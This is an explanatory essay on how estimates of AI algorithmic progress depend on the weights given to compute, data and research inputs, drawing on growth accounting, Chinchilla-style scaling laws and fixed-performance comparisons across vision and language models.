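# How estimates of algorithmic progress in AI depend on the weights given to compute, data and research inputs

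## What algorithmic progress measures and where the input weights enter

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is the part of AI improvement that comes from better ways of training models, rather than from more hardware or more training text. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls each year. At 3x a year, matching a model's performance takes a third of the original computing after one year and a ninth after two. The better methods include new network architectures, new procedures for adjusting the network during training, and new ways of splitting a budget between a larger model and more text. Many estimates also include improvements in the quality of the text, which is why Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on AI models, prefers the term "software progress" in a newsletter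 essay.

Nobody observes this rate directly, because developers change their hardware, data and methods at the same time. An analyst can see that models improved and used more computing, estimate how much of the improvement the extra computing accounts for, and attribute the rest to methods. The estimated rate therefore depends on how much credit each unit of computing receives. That credit is an input weight, the proportional change in an output attributed to a one per cent change in an input.

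Governments and forecasters use the resulting figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to review, puts the gain in efficiency at 2x to 6x a year. It takes this rate from one study, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.8x a year, with a range from 1.8x to 5.3x. The report also warns regulators that, at the upper bound of current estimates, equal capabilities could take 10 to 100 times less computing by 2030. This seems inconsistent with its upper bound of 6x a year, which compounds to about 1,300x over four years, while 2x gives 16x and 3x gives 81x. *The Economics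 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2024 study's central rate of 3x to judge whether AI systems that help with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Performance plotted against compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and D is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the training text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens uses about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

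Algorithmic progress can be pictured on a graph of model performance against the logarithm of training compute, where each step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. If a developer trains larger and larger models with the same method, the points climb to the right and, with a suitable measure of performance, lie close to a straight line. Accuracy on a single test is not very suitable because it flattens out near 0% and 100%, so researchers tend to use a composite of many tests or the loss, which is the model's error in predicting text and falls as the model improves. A better method reaches each level of performance with less compute, so it produces a second line to the left of the first.

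The width of the gap between the lines is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. Its height is the extra performance the new method delivers for the same compute. The height equals the width times the slope of the line, so converting a measured gain in performance into a saving in compute requires knowing the slope.

The width is called the compute-equivalent gain, a term from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To measure it, researchers train one model by the old method, making the best use of compute C, and another with the same compute and the new technique, which performs better. They then work out the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the better model. The gain is C′/C, so if the old method would need five times the compute, the gain is 5.

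Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than training models themselves, so they could often give only a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 is much larger and took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from the tools on those tests exceeds 20. For InstructGPT, which was trained further on human examples and preferences, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 3,900 on following instructions and found none on many other language tests. A compute-equivalent gain is therefore specific to a test. As they point out, it is also specific to a family of models and a scale, and a gain of 5 on one benchmark need not be worth as much overall as five times the compute.

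Effective compute applies the same idea over time. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year. If methods have become five times as efficient since then, a run of 10^24 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^24. A single multiplier works at every scale only if the two lines are parallel. If the new line is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows, so large models gain more than small ones. Economists and AI researchers call such an improvement scale-dependent, and a single yearly factor cannot fully describe it.

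### The residual in growth accounting

Subtracting the contribution of the inputs and naming what is left is an old procedure in economics. Robert Solow used it in 1957 to find out how much of the growth of the US economy came from technical change. *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of university lecture notes, lays out his model: output Q depends on the capital stock K, employment L and a level of technology A, as

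Q = A × K^α × L^β, with α + β = 1.

In growth rates this becomes

growth of A = growth of Q − α × growth of K − β × growth of L.

The left-hand side is the residual, the growth attributed to technology. Suppose output grows 3% a year, capital 4% and employment 1%, with α at 0.3 and β at 0.7. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.7, which leaves 1.1 for technology. If α and β are both 0.5, capital accounts for 2 points and labour for 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for technology.

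Solow could get the exponents from income data because he assumed that each input earns its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it yields. In this model the marginal product of labour is β × Q/L. If the wage equals that amount, total wages are β × Q, so β is labour's share of national income, which is available in the national accounts. Solow also assumed constant returns to scale, which means that the two exponents add up to one, so α is the remaining share of income.

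However, the weights are accurate only if the assumptions behind them hold. Under constant returns and competition, a change in demand for a product should not change the residual, because it does not change technology. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* reports that this test fails in many industries, apparently mainly because of increasing returns and market power. When firms can charge more than the competitive price, the income shares no longer equal the exponents, and the residual includes the resulting error.

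AI training lacks even these imperfect shares. A benchmark score or a loss has no market price, so there is no income from it to divide between the owners of the chips and the owners of the text. Cunningham and colleagues looked for estimates of what AI companies spend on training data and found few. Better spending data would solve only part of this problem. If a company chose its inputs to minimise cost, analysts could infer the relative weights of compute and data from its spending, but not how many points doubling compute adds to a capability score. They have to estimate that number from models already trained, find it by experiment, or assume it.

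### The central formula

Let a model's score rise in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute. Call the slope of that line k, the compute slope: the gain in score credited to a given proportional increase in training compute. Over a year, suppose the best score rises by P and training compute grows by g, while algorithmic progress is a, with g and a both in logarithms. Effective compute then grows by a + g, and the score rises by

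P = k × (a + g).

Rearranging gives algorithmic progress:

a = P/k − g.

The first term, P/k, is how much effective compute would have had to grow for the old method to produce the whole improvement. The second is how much the compute developers used actually grew. All three terms must use the same unit, either doublings or log points (natural logarithms). One doubling is 0.69 log points, and a rate of 1.10 log points a year means growth by a factor of about 3 each year.

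The formula can also be written as a = (P − k × g)/k, where the compute slope k appears twice. In the numerator, it determines how many points of the improvement to attribute to compute and subtract. In the denominator, it converts the remaining points into compute. Solow needed his weights only for the subtraction, because his A multiplies output and he could leave the residual in units of output. Algorithmic progress multiplies an input, so the residual must be converted into units of that input. A higher slope lowers the estimate in both places, because more of the improvement is attributed to compute and each remaining point is worth less compute.

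A hypothetical example shows how strongly the estimate depends on the weight given to compute. Suppose the best score rises 10 points in a year while training compute grows 4-fold, which is two doublings. Every row below uses these same observations and changes only the score gain assumed for each doubling of compute.

| Points credited to one doubling of compute | Points credited to compute | Points left over | Left over, in doublings | Algorithmic progress |
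|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 8x a year |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4x a year |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4x a year |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

Raising the slope from 2 points per doubling of compute to 4 cuts the leftover improvement from 6 points to 2, a factor of three. Measured in doublings, it falls from 3 to 0.5, a factor of six, because each point now equals half as many doublings. Smaller errors also matter. If the true slope is 2.5, the estimate should be 4x, but an analyst who uses 2.75 gets 3.1x and one who uses 2.25 gets 5.4x. An error in compute growth enters the calculation only once. If compute had actually grown 5-fold, the estimate at a slope of 2.5 would be 3.2x.

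The units of the score cancel in the formula only if P and k come from the same scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) comb
ined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts each result from the difference between the two, multiplied by a slope specific to the benchmark. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine the size of a unit. The paper sets it by convention, giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a slope of one. On that scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That interval alone moves P/k by about a fifth in either direction, before accounting for uncertainty in k.

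The same method applies to the Epoch Capabilities Index, but with different units. Cunningham and colleagues take its compute slope to be about 6.5 points per log point of compute, or 4.5 points per doubling. Dividing 0.55 by 6.5 would be meaningless because the two figures come from different scales. The result would be tiny, and subtracting compute growth from it would wrongly imply a steep decline in algorithmic efficiency.

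Some methods divide by an input weight without calculating P or g separately. In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues fitted a scaling law, which predicts loss from model size and data, and added a term for time. To convert the effect of time into a reduction in the resources needed, they divided the time coefficient by the scaling exponent, which is the input weight in that formula. If the exponent were half as large and the time coefficient the same, the estimated rate of progress in log points would double.

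### Four things called weights

Studies of algorithmic progress use "weight", or a similar term, for several different choices, only some of which assign credit to a training input.

Strictly speaking, the weights are the exponents and slopes on training inputs, and k is the simplest case. A study with separate terms for model size and data has an exponent for each. These weights are estimated from a fit or an experiment, and their margin of error should carry through to the final rate.

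Before fitting a model, an analyst has to choose which inputs to count. Leaving an input out gives it a weight of zero, so if it was improving, its contribution ends up in the residual. In the invented case, with 2.5 points per doubling, suppose that 2 of the 10 points came from cleaner training text. An analyst who counts the text has 3 points left over instead of 5, and estimated algorithmic progress falls from 4x to 2.3x a year. The 4x figure is still a fair measure of software progress, which includes better data, but it is a mistake to read it as the gain from new algorithms alone. Compute can also be undercounted. If every developer's true compute is twice the recorded figure, the growth rate g is unaffected and so is the estimate. But if the unrecorded part grows faster than the rest, the measured g is too low, and some of the gain from compute is counted as algorithmic progress.

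Shares of research inputs enter in a later calculation. To estimate what AI research yields, economists divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which combines researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input by its share of research spending, arguing that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to what that input contributes. These shares do not change P/k − g, but they affect what people conclude from it about the future.

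Averaging weights determine how much each model, performance threshold or study counts towards a headline figure. Suppose comparisons at three levels of performance give 2x, 4x and 100x a year. The median is 4x, the geometric mean about 9x and the ordinary mean about 35x, so the choice of average alone can change the answer almost ninefold. Choosing which models to include in the data is also a weighting decision of this kind. In the 2024 study, Ho and colleagues kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50, because several similar models from the same authors can make a fit look more certain than it is. They got consistent results with an alternative method that accounted for the similarity directly. None of these choices assigns credit to compute or data, so they are not input weights.

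## Comparisons at a fixed level of performance

The simplest way to estimate algorithmic progress does not require the compute slope k. An analyst picks a level of performance, such as 80% accuracy on a test, and lists the models that reach it, with their release dates and training compute. The analyst keeps only the first model to reach that level and each later model that used less compute than all the earlier ones, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. If the line falls by 0.48 a year in base-10 logarithms, the compute needed falls 3-fold each year.

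In the formula a = P/k − g, holding performance fixed sets P to zero, which leaves a = −g. Algorithmic progress is then the rate at which training compute falls from one record to the next. This method requires no slope estimate, but it still gives compute full weight and gives none to data or to the computing used to run the finished model. Any reduction in training compute that comes from changes in those two inputs therefore counts as algorithmic progress.

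The slope drops out only if the models perform equally well. Few models have exactly the same score, so analysts usually accept any model at or above the level, or within a narrow band around it. When a later model exceeds the level, the estimate leaves out its extra performance and is therefore too low.

### Image recognition from 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success at recognising objects in photographs set off a wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained AlexNet and most of its successors on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The target was AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1%, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. They calculated the compute each network needed to reach this target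 by multiplying the operations per photograph, the number of photographs and the number of passes through the collection.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" reports that the number of operations needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which it describes as a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet and half as many operations per pass.

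Some of the measured gain depended on details of the training. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, decline smoothly rather than in steps. This often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without much effect on final accuracy. They also noticed that AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30x rather than 44x, but over seven years this only lowers the annual gain from 1.7x to 1.6x.

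The choice of resource made a larger difference. The compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger network from 2015, fell 10-fold, but the dollar cost fell 184-fold in a public contest, from $2,323 to $12.60. The drop in dollar cost also reflects cheaper hardware, lower cloud prices and better use of the chips.

### How the chosen level changes the rate

Hernandez and Brown had worried that their result would depend heavily on the accuracy level they chose. But at ResNet-50's accuracy they found a halving time of 17 months, almost the same as at AlexNet's. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated halving times on ImageNet for a wider range of accuracy levels, but counted only the network's best guess. The yearly factors below are calculated from those halving times.

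| Accuracy required | Halving time in months | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9x |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0x |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5x |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7x |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000x |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold between easy and hard performance levels. This is a ratio of halving times, or equivalently of rates in log points. As yearly factors, the estimates run from about 3x to 250,000x. Nearly all of the variation comes from the 88% level, since the yearly factor rises only from 2.9x to 4.7x between 60% and 84%. The best models trained without additional data reached about 87% at the time, so the 88% estimate probably rests on a few models that appeared close together.

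Even with plenty of data, there is reason to expect faster rates at harder levels. Developers can reach an easy level with an old method by adding compute, so a new method does not save much compute. At a hard level, the old method might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it, in which case almost all of the improvement counts as algorithmic.

However, the level of performance does not seem to explain why Erdil and Besiroglu estimate faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. Their preferred figure, from a fitted model, is a halving of the compute required every nine months, compared with Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. They attribute part of the gap to AlexNet's low accuracy, but AlexNet scores about 63% by their count, and their own halving time near that level is under eight months. Their other explanation seems more plausible to me on these numbers. Hernandez and Brown ran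 old networks with modern software, which may have made those networks look more efficient than they originally were.

Estimates of progress also depend on the measure of performance. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that language models' error in predicting text has fallen fairly steadily, while the length of text they can process at once grew slowly until around 2022 and then rose sharply. An analyst who tracked text length would get a very different history of progress from one who tracked prediction error.

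### Language models from 2023 to 2025

Recent language models give much higher rates. Aaron Scher estimated them in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He took training compute estimates from Epoch AI's database, leaving out the least certain ones. He measured performance with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averaged ten benchmarks at the time. He set a threshold every five points from 5 to 65 and fitted a line through the record-setting models at each.

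Scher combined the lines by weighting each threshold according to his own judgement. He gave the lowest thresholds less weight because the data contain few weak models from before 2023. For example, GPT-4 scores 21.5 and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although cheaper models had probably passed at least the lowest of these earlier. He gave no weight to thresholds of 50 and above, none of which had more than two models on its line.

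The table shows the nine thresholds with a positive weight. The last column gives the slowest and fastest rates obtained by removing one record-setting model and recomputing the records.

| Score required | Models on the line | Weight | Yearly fall in compute | Range with one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 16x | 9x to 22x |
| 10 | 3 | 5 | 70x | 1.2x to 10 million x |
| 15 | 6 | 8 | 11x | 8x to 13x |
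| 20 | 8 | 9 | 9x | 8x to 33x |
| 25 | 7 | 9 | 210x | 50x to 320x |
| 30 | 5 | 8 | 17x | 14x to 26x |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26x | 21x to 9,500x |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 16x | 9x to 17,000x |
| 45 | 6 | 8 | 30,000x | 3,300x to 210,000x |

### Short intervals and single models

The 30,000x annual rate at 45 points comes from a line that covers less than seven months. The fitted compute falls roughly 300-fold over that time, which extrapolates to 30,000x over a full year. The line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a very large amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Algorithms did not improve that much in a week. Without Grok 3, the rate falls to about 3,300x, which is still implausible.

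For two models with equal performance, the yearly rate is the ratio of their compute, raised to the power 1/t, where t is the number of years between them. Any error in the ratio is raised to the same power. If one compute figure is wrong by a factor of 5, the yearly rate is off by a factor of 1.26 for models seven years apart and by 5^12, or about 244 million, for models one month apart.

Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2025 paper, with results from 2x to 400x a year. They also give a real example. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. If that difference were all algorithmic progress, the rate would be 5^12x a year, but it more likely reflects how differently the two companies used their compute. In its newsletter essay, Epoch AI treats rates like these as outliers and relies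 more on the median line.

Keeping only the model with the least compute increases the effect of data errors, because it tends to select models whose compute has been underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200x a year because of a couple of wrong database entries, which he then corrected.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B had caused the high results, because their developers seemed to have used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x a year and the median stayed at 16x. Shah withdrew the claim, although he still thought the fall in the mean was large for the removal of only two models.

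Removing one model at a time supports a rate well above the 3x found for earlier language models, since the rate stays above 7x at eight of the nine thresholds whichever model is removed. The removals give much less support to any particular figure, because at 10, 35 and 40 points removing a single model can change the rate by a factor of hundreds or more. The lines also share models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than nine independent measurements would be.

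### Averaging the lines

Scher's headline range of 16x to 60x a year comes from summarising the same lines in two ways. The median is 16x, and his weighted mean of the log slopes is equivalent to 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

The gap between the median and the weighted mean comes mostly from the line at 45 points, which has 12% of the weight but supplies 30% of the weighted total. Without it, the weighted mean drops to 25x. The subjective weights matter less, since giving all twelve lines equal weight still produces a mean of 30x. The median includes three thresholds that have no weight in the mean, but the median of the nine weighted thresholds is almost the same, at about 17x. Averaging the yearly factors directly, instead of their logarithms, produces about 2,500x, nearly all of it from the 45-point line.

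A median can be less stable than a weighted mean. When Scher added models with uncertain compute estimates, including Grok 4, the rates at 50 points and above rose to an absurd 100 million x a year or more. These rates pushed the median from 16x to 70x, but the weighted mean changed little, to 55x, because those thresholds had no weight. With only the most reliable compute estimates, the median was 13x and the weighted mean 47x. Scher's own overall estimate is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x, which seems to reflect the evidence more fairly than the 60x in his title.

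### Catch-up and frontier progress

Scher measures what he calls catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed for a level of performance falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the best performance developers can achieve with the compute available. Measuring frontier progress directly would require finding out how much compute developers would have needed to match a 2018 model with 2012 methods, and nobody ran that experiment.

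Catch-up estimates involve scaling new methods down to an old level of performance, while the frontier question is about what it would take for old methods to reach a new level. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* notes that people often confuse the two, though the answers may differ. Some new methods work well only at large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern type of image network, performed poorly when given only as much compute as a network from 1989.

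Catch-up can be faster because the first developer to reach a level often uses more compute than necessary. Followers know the level is achievable, may learn how the first developer reached it, and can train on the output of existing models. But catch-up estimates miss the breakthrough that made the level reachable. Hernandez and Brown start counting at AlexNet, so they leave out whatever compute AlexNet saved over earlier methods. They suggest that scaling up an older game-playing system to match AlphaGo, the program that beat leading Go players, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. For this reason, they think 44x may strongly understate progress in image recognition.

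Shah agrees that 3x a year is too low for catch-up, but he thinks Scher's method overstates it. Developers may tune later models to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into the training text. Later models also use more compute to answer. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released seven and a half months later. The newer model scored higher with about 11 times less training compute, but it generated around 60 million tokens to complete the index, against 8.5 million for the older one. Scher considers running costs too small to matter much for dangerous uses, but Shah thinks they matter for the tasks that are economically useful today.

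The relevant rate depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year and warns that developers may eventually be able to train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. That warning concerns catch-up. Over two years, 60x would cut the compute needed 3,600-fold, against 9-fold at 3x. The range reflects more than uncertainty about one quantity, because the 3x covers initial training from 2012 to 2023, while the 60x covers catch-up from 2023 to 2025 and includes gains from later stages of training. Someone asking how much faster the best models would improve if AI systems took over AI research needs the frontier rate, which a fixed-level comparison does not provide.

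### No weight on data

Giving data no weight introduced little error in Hernandez and Brown's study because every network was trained on the same photographs, so better data could not explain any of the 44-fold reduction in compute. The language models in Scher's data were trained on different texts, and later developers may have needed less compute partly because their text was better. His rates therefore measure software progress, which can include better data as well as better algorithms.

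An analyst can test a fixed-level estimate by changing the threshold, leaving out models or averaging the lines differently, but none of these tests shows how much of the saving came from data. Counting data instead of compute does not help, because it gives data full weight and compute none. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues describes earlier work of this kind, which found that the number of training samples AI systems need to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the level. Weighing data and compute against each other requires a formula with a separate term for each.

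## Fitted scaling laws that weight model size and data separately

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted such a formula to the results of more than 400 language models. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The formula predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

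L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is not completely predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. These two terms make up the reducible loss, and the constants A and B scale them. The exponents α and β are the input weights. 1% more parameters cuts the second term by about α%, and 1% more tokens cuts the third by about β%.

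Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their scaling law to work out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress use it to convert a fall in loss from better methods into an equivalent amount of compute.

### One weight for compute from two exponents

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. An analyst who gives compute full credit and then credits tokens separately therefore counts the tokens twice. To weight data separately, the analyst instead splits compute into parameters and tokens and gives each its own weight.

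The weight on compute as a whole follows from the two exponents if developers split their budget in the best way. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% fewer tokens. The first change lowers the parameter term by α per cent and the second raises the data term by β per cent. At the best split the two effects cancel, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by moving some of the budget. This means that

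α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is then β/(α+β) of the reducible loss, and the data term is α/(α+β). One per cent more parameters therefore cuts the reducible loss by α × β/(α+β) per cent. One per cent more tokens cuts it by β × α/(α+β) per cent, which is the same number. Since both inputs have the same weight, it makes no difference, for a small increase in compute, which of them the developer adds. The reducible loss falls as

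C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

If the exponents on model size and data are both 0.35, the exponent on compute is 0.175, and doubling compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11%. An analyst can use this exponent as the compute slope k, dividing an improvement in log points by it to get the equivalent compute.

### Two fits to the same training runs

Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce them without the original data. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit gave nearly the same exponent for parameters but a much higher one for tokens, 0.37.

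Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes. The original paper had rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the predicted data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger problem was that Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over training runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller values made the fitting program stop before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed this explanation, which also accounts for their very narrow confidence intervals. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, such narrow intervals would have required about 600,000 training runs.

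*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides a third fit, which uses runs by Hoffmann and colleagues on a different collection of text and sets the two exponents equal. The last three columns below are calculated from the unrounded exponents.

| Fit | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Irreducible loss | Exponent for compute | Compute worth of a 10% cut in reducible loss | Compute worth of halving it |
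|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.69 | 0.155 | 2.0x | 88x |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 | 0.178 | 1.8x | 49x |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 1.87 | 0.176 | 1.8x | 51x |

The choice of fit hardly matters for a small improvement but changes the estimate by a factor of almost two for a large one. The agreement between the last two rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three fits rely on training runs from the same researchers.

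The estimate of irreducible loss also matters, because nobody observes the reducible loss directly. Suppose a better method lowers the loss from 2.10 to 2.05 at the same compute. With the original fit, the reducible loss falls from 0.41 to 0.36, a cut of 12%, which is equivalent to using 2.3x the compute. With the replication, it falls from 0.28 to 0.23, a cut of 18%, equivalent to 3.0x. Comparing only the exponents would wrongly suggest that the replication gives the smaller gain, since it gives less compute for each percentage cut. Its gain is larger here because it treats less of the loss as reducible, so the same improvement is a larger percentage cut.

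The exponents also affect the estimated gain from using the formula to split compute between model size and data. Gopher has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the formula recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests. An optimally split model could match Gopher's loss with 3.1 times less compute according to the original fit, or 2.0 times less according to the replication.

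The advice about how to split a compute budget between parameters and tokens is better established than the weight on compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice under various changes to the analysis. But the way the best split changes with the budget depends only on the ratio of the two exponents, while the amount of compute an improvement is equivalent to depends on their size. If both exponents are 0.25, or both are 0.45, developers should increase parameters and tokens at the same rate. A 10% cut in reducible loss is equivalent to increasing compute 2.3x in the first case and 1.6x in the second.

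Extrapolation makes the uncertainty much larger. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and searched each for fits that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. They then extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the set, the extreme fits differed by 14x to 146x in the compute they implied for a target loss. Part of this difference came from the standard procedure, whose fitting error was 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. Better fitting would not remove all of it, because on an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the smallest possible error still differed by about 75x.

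*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The formula fits the original runs well, but its predictions for larger models get worse as the gap in compute grows. It therefore seems reasonable to use the formula to convert a modest improvement at a scale where researchers have trained models, but risky to use it for models thousands of times larger.

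### Small models trained on many tokens

Developers often depart on purpose from the split between model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts that split at about 20 tokens per parameter and explains that developers may train a small model on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. A single weight for compute gives the wrong answer for models trained this way.

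The table compares three models that each use 6 × 10^22 FLOP, with losses calculated from the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues. The first row extrapolates well beyond the 500 billion tokens of the original runs, so its numbers are only illustrative.

| Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Share due to limited model size | Cut from doubling parameters | Cut from doubling tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
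| 1 billion | 10 trillion | 0.39 | 91% | 19% | 2% |
| 10 billion | 1 trillion | 0.25 | 65% | 14% | 8% |
| 23 billion | 440 billion | 0.24 | 51% | 11% | 11% |

Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles compute in every row. For the smallest model, doubling the parameters cuts the reducible loss by 19%, while doubling the tokens cuts it by only 2%, because the model's size accounts for almost all of the remaining loss. An analyst who applied the weight from the best split between parameters and tokens would expect a cut of about 12% either way. If the developer had added tokens, the analyst would overestimate the contribution of compute and underestimate that of better methods.

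A model with the optimal split between size and data could reach the same loss as the smallest model with about one-eighteenth of the training compute. When developers start to train smaller models for longer to save money on running them, the change therefore appears as a loss of efficiency in an estimate based on training compute alone.

### Compute and images in computer vision

Erdil and Besiroglu used a related formula in their 2022 study of ImageNet, but replaced model size with compute because it fitted their data better. They modelled accuracy as the product of two factors, each between 0 and 1. One rises with compute, the other rises with the number of training images, and both rise with the date. A low value for either factor limits accuracy however high the other is. When both are close to 1, the error rate is approximately the sum of two terms like those in Hoffmann and colleagues'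 formula.

The two date effects allow for compute-augmenting progress, which lets a developer reach the same accuracy with less compute, and data-augmenting progress, which lets a developer reach it with fewer images. Erdil and Besiroglu found the rate of each by dividing its yearly effect by the weight on the corresponding input. For compute, the yearly effect was 0.159 and the weight was 0.154, so a year of progress was worth about one log point of compute. The paper gives this as an expansion of about 101% a year, measured in log points, which means effective compute grew by a factor of about 2.7 a year rather than doubling.

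Refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data gave a halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. That is equivalent to progress of about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.4x to 10x. Data-augmenting progress was estimated at 0.38 log points a year, but its interval ran from −0.47 to 1.34, so the data do not show whether it happened at all. The headline nine-month figure covers only compute-augmenting progress.

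Much of the uncertainty comes from the weight on compute, whose interval runs from 0.075 to 0.229. With the yearly effect held at 0.159, those two limits imply algorithmic progress of 8.3x and 2.0x a year. The weight on data was even harder to estimate. When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula without further assumptions, about 5% of the resamples produced unrealistic values for it. They therefore added prior distributions centred on zero, which pull the weights towards zero unless there is enough evidence in the data for other values. They chose the strength of this pull by testing how well the formula predicted results left out of the fit. This is a sensible remedy for a small dataset, but the estimated weights then partly reflect the priors.

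### Language models from 2012 to 2023

For their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues returned to separate terms for parameters and tokens. They collected results from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 usable models. Their measure of performance was the loss on three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They added a yearly decline to each term of the scaling law:

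L = A/N^α × e^(−p × t) + B/D^β × e^(−q × t)

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and p and q are the yearly rates at which better methods shrink the two terms. The formula leaves out the irreducible loss E, which Ho and colleagues could not estimate well. Adding it made little difference to their halving times.

Dividing each yearly rate by its exponent turns it into growth in an input. In the first version of the study, q is 0.036 and β is 0.040, so a year of better methods lowers the data term as much as 0.90 log points more tokens would, or about 2.5 times as many. For parameters, p is 0.004 and α is 0.068, which gives 0.06 log points. Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the growth rates add up:

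algorithmic progress = p/α + q/β

The total is 0.96 log points, or 2.6x a year, so the compute needed halves about every 8.7 months. The study's own central estimate, the median over resampled data, is 8.4 months.

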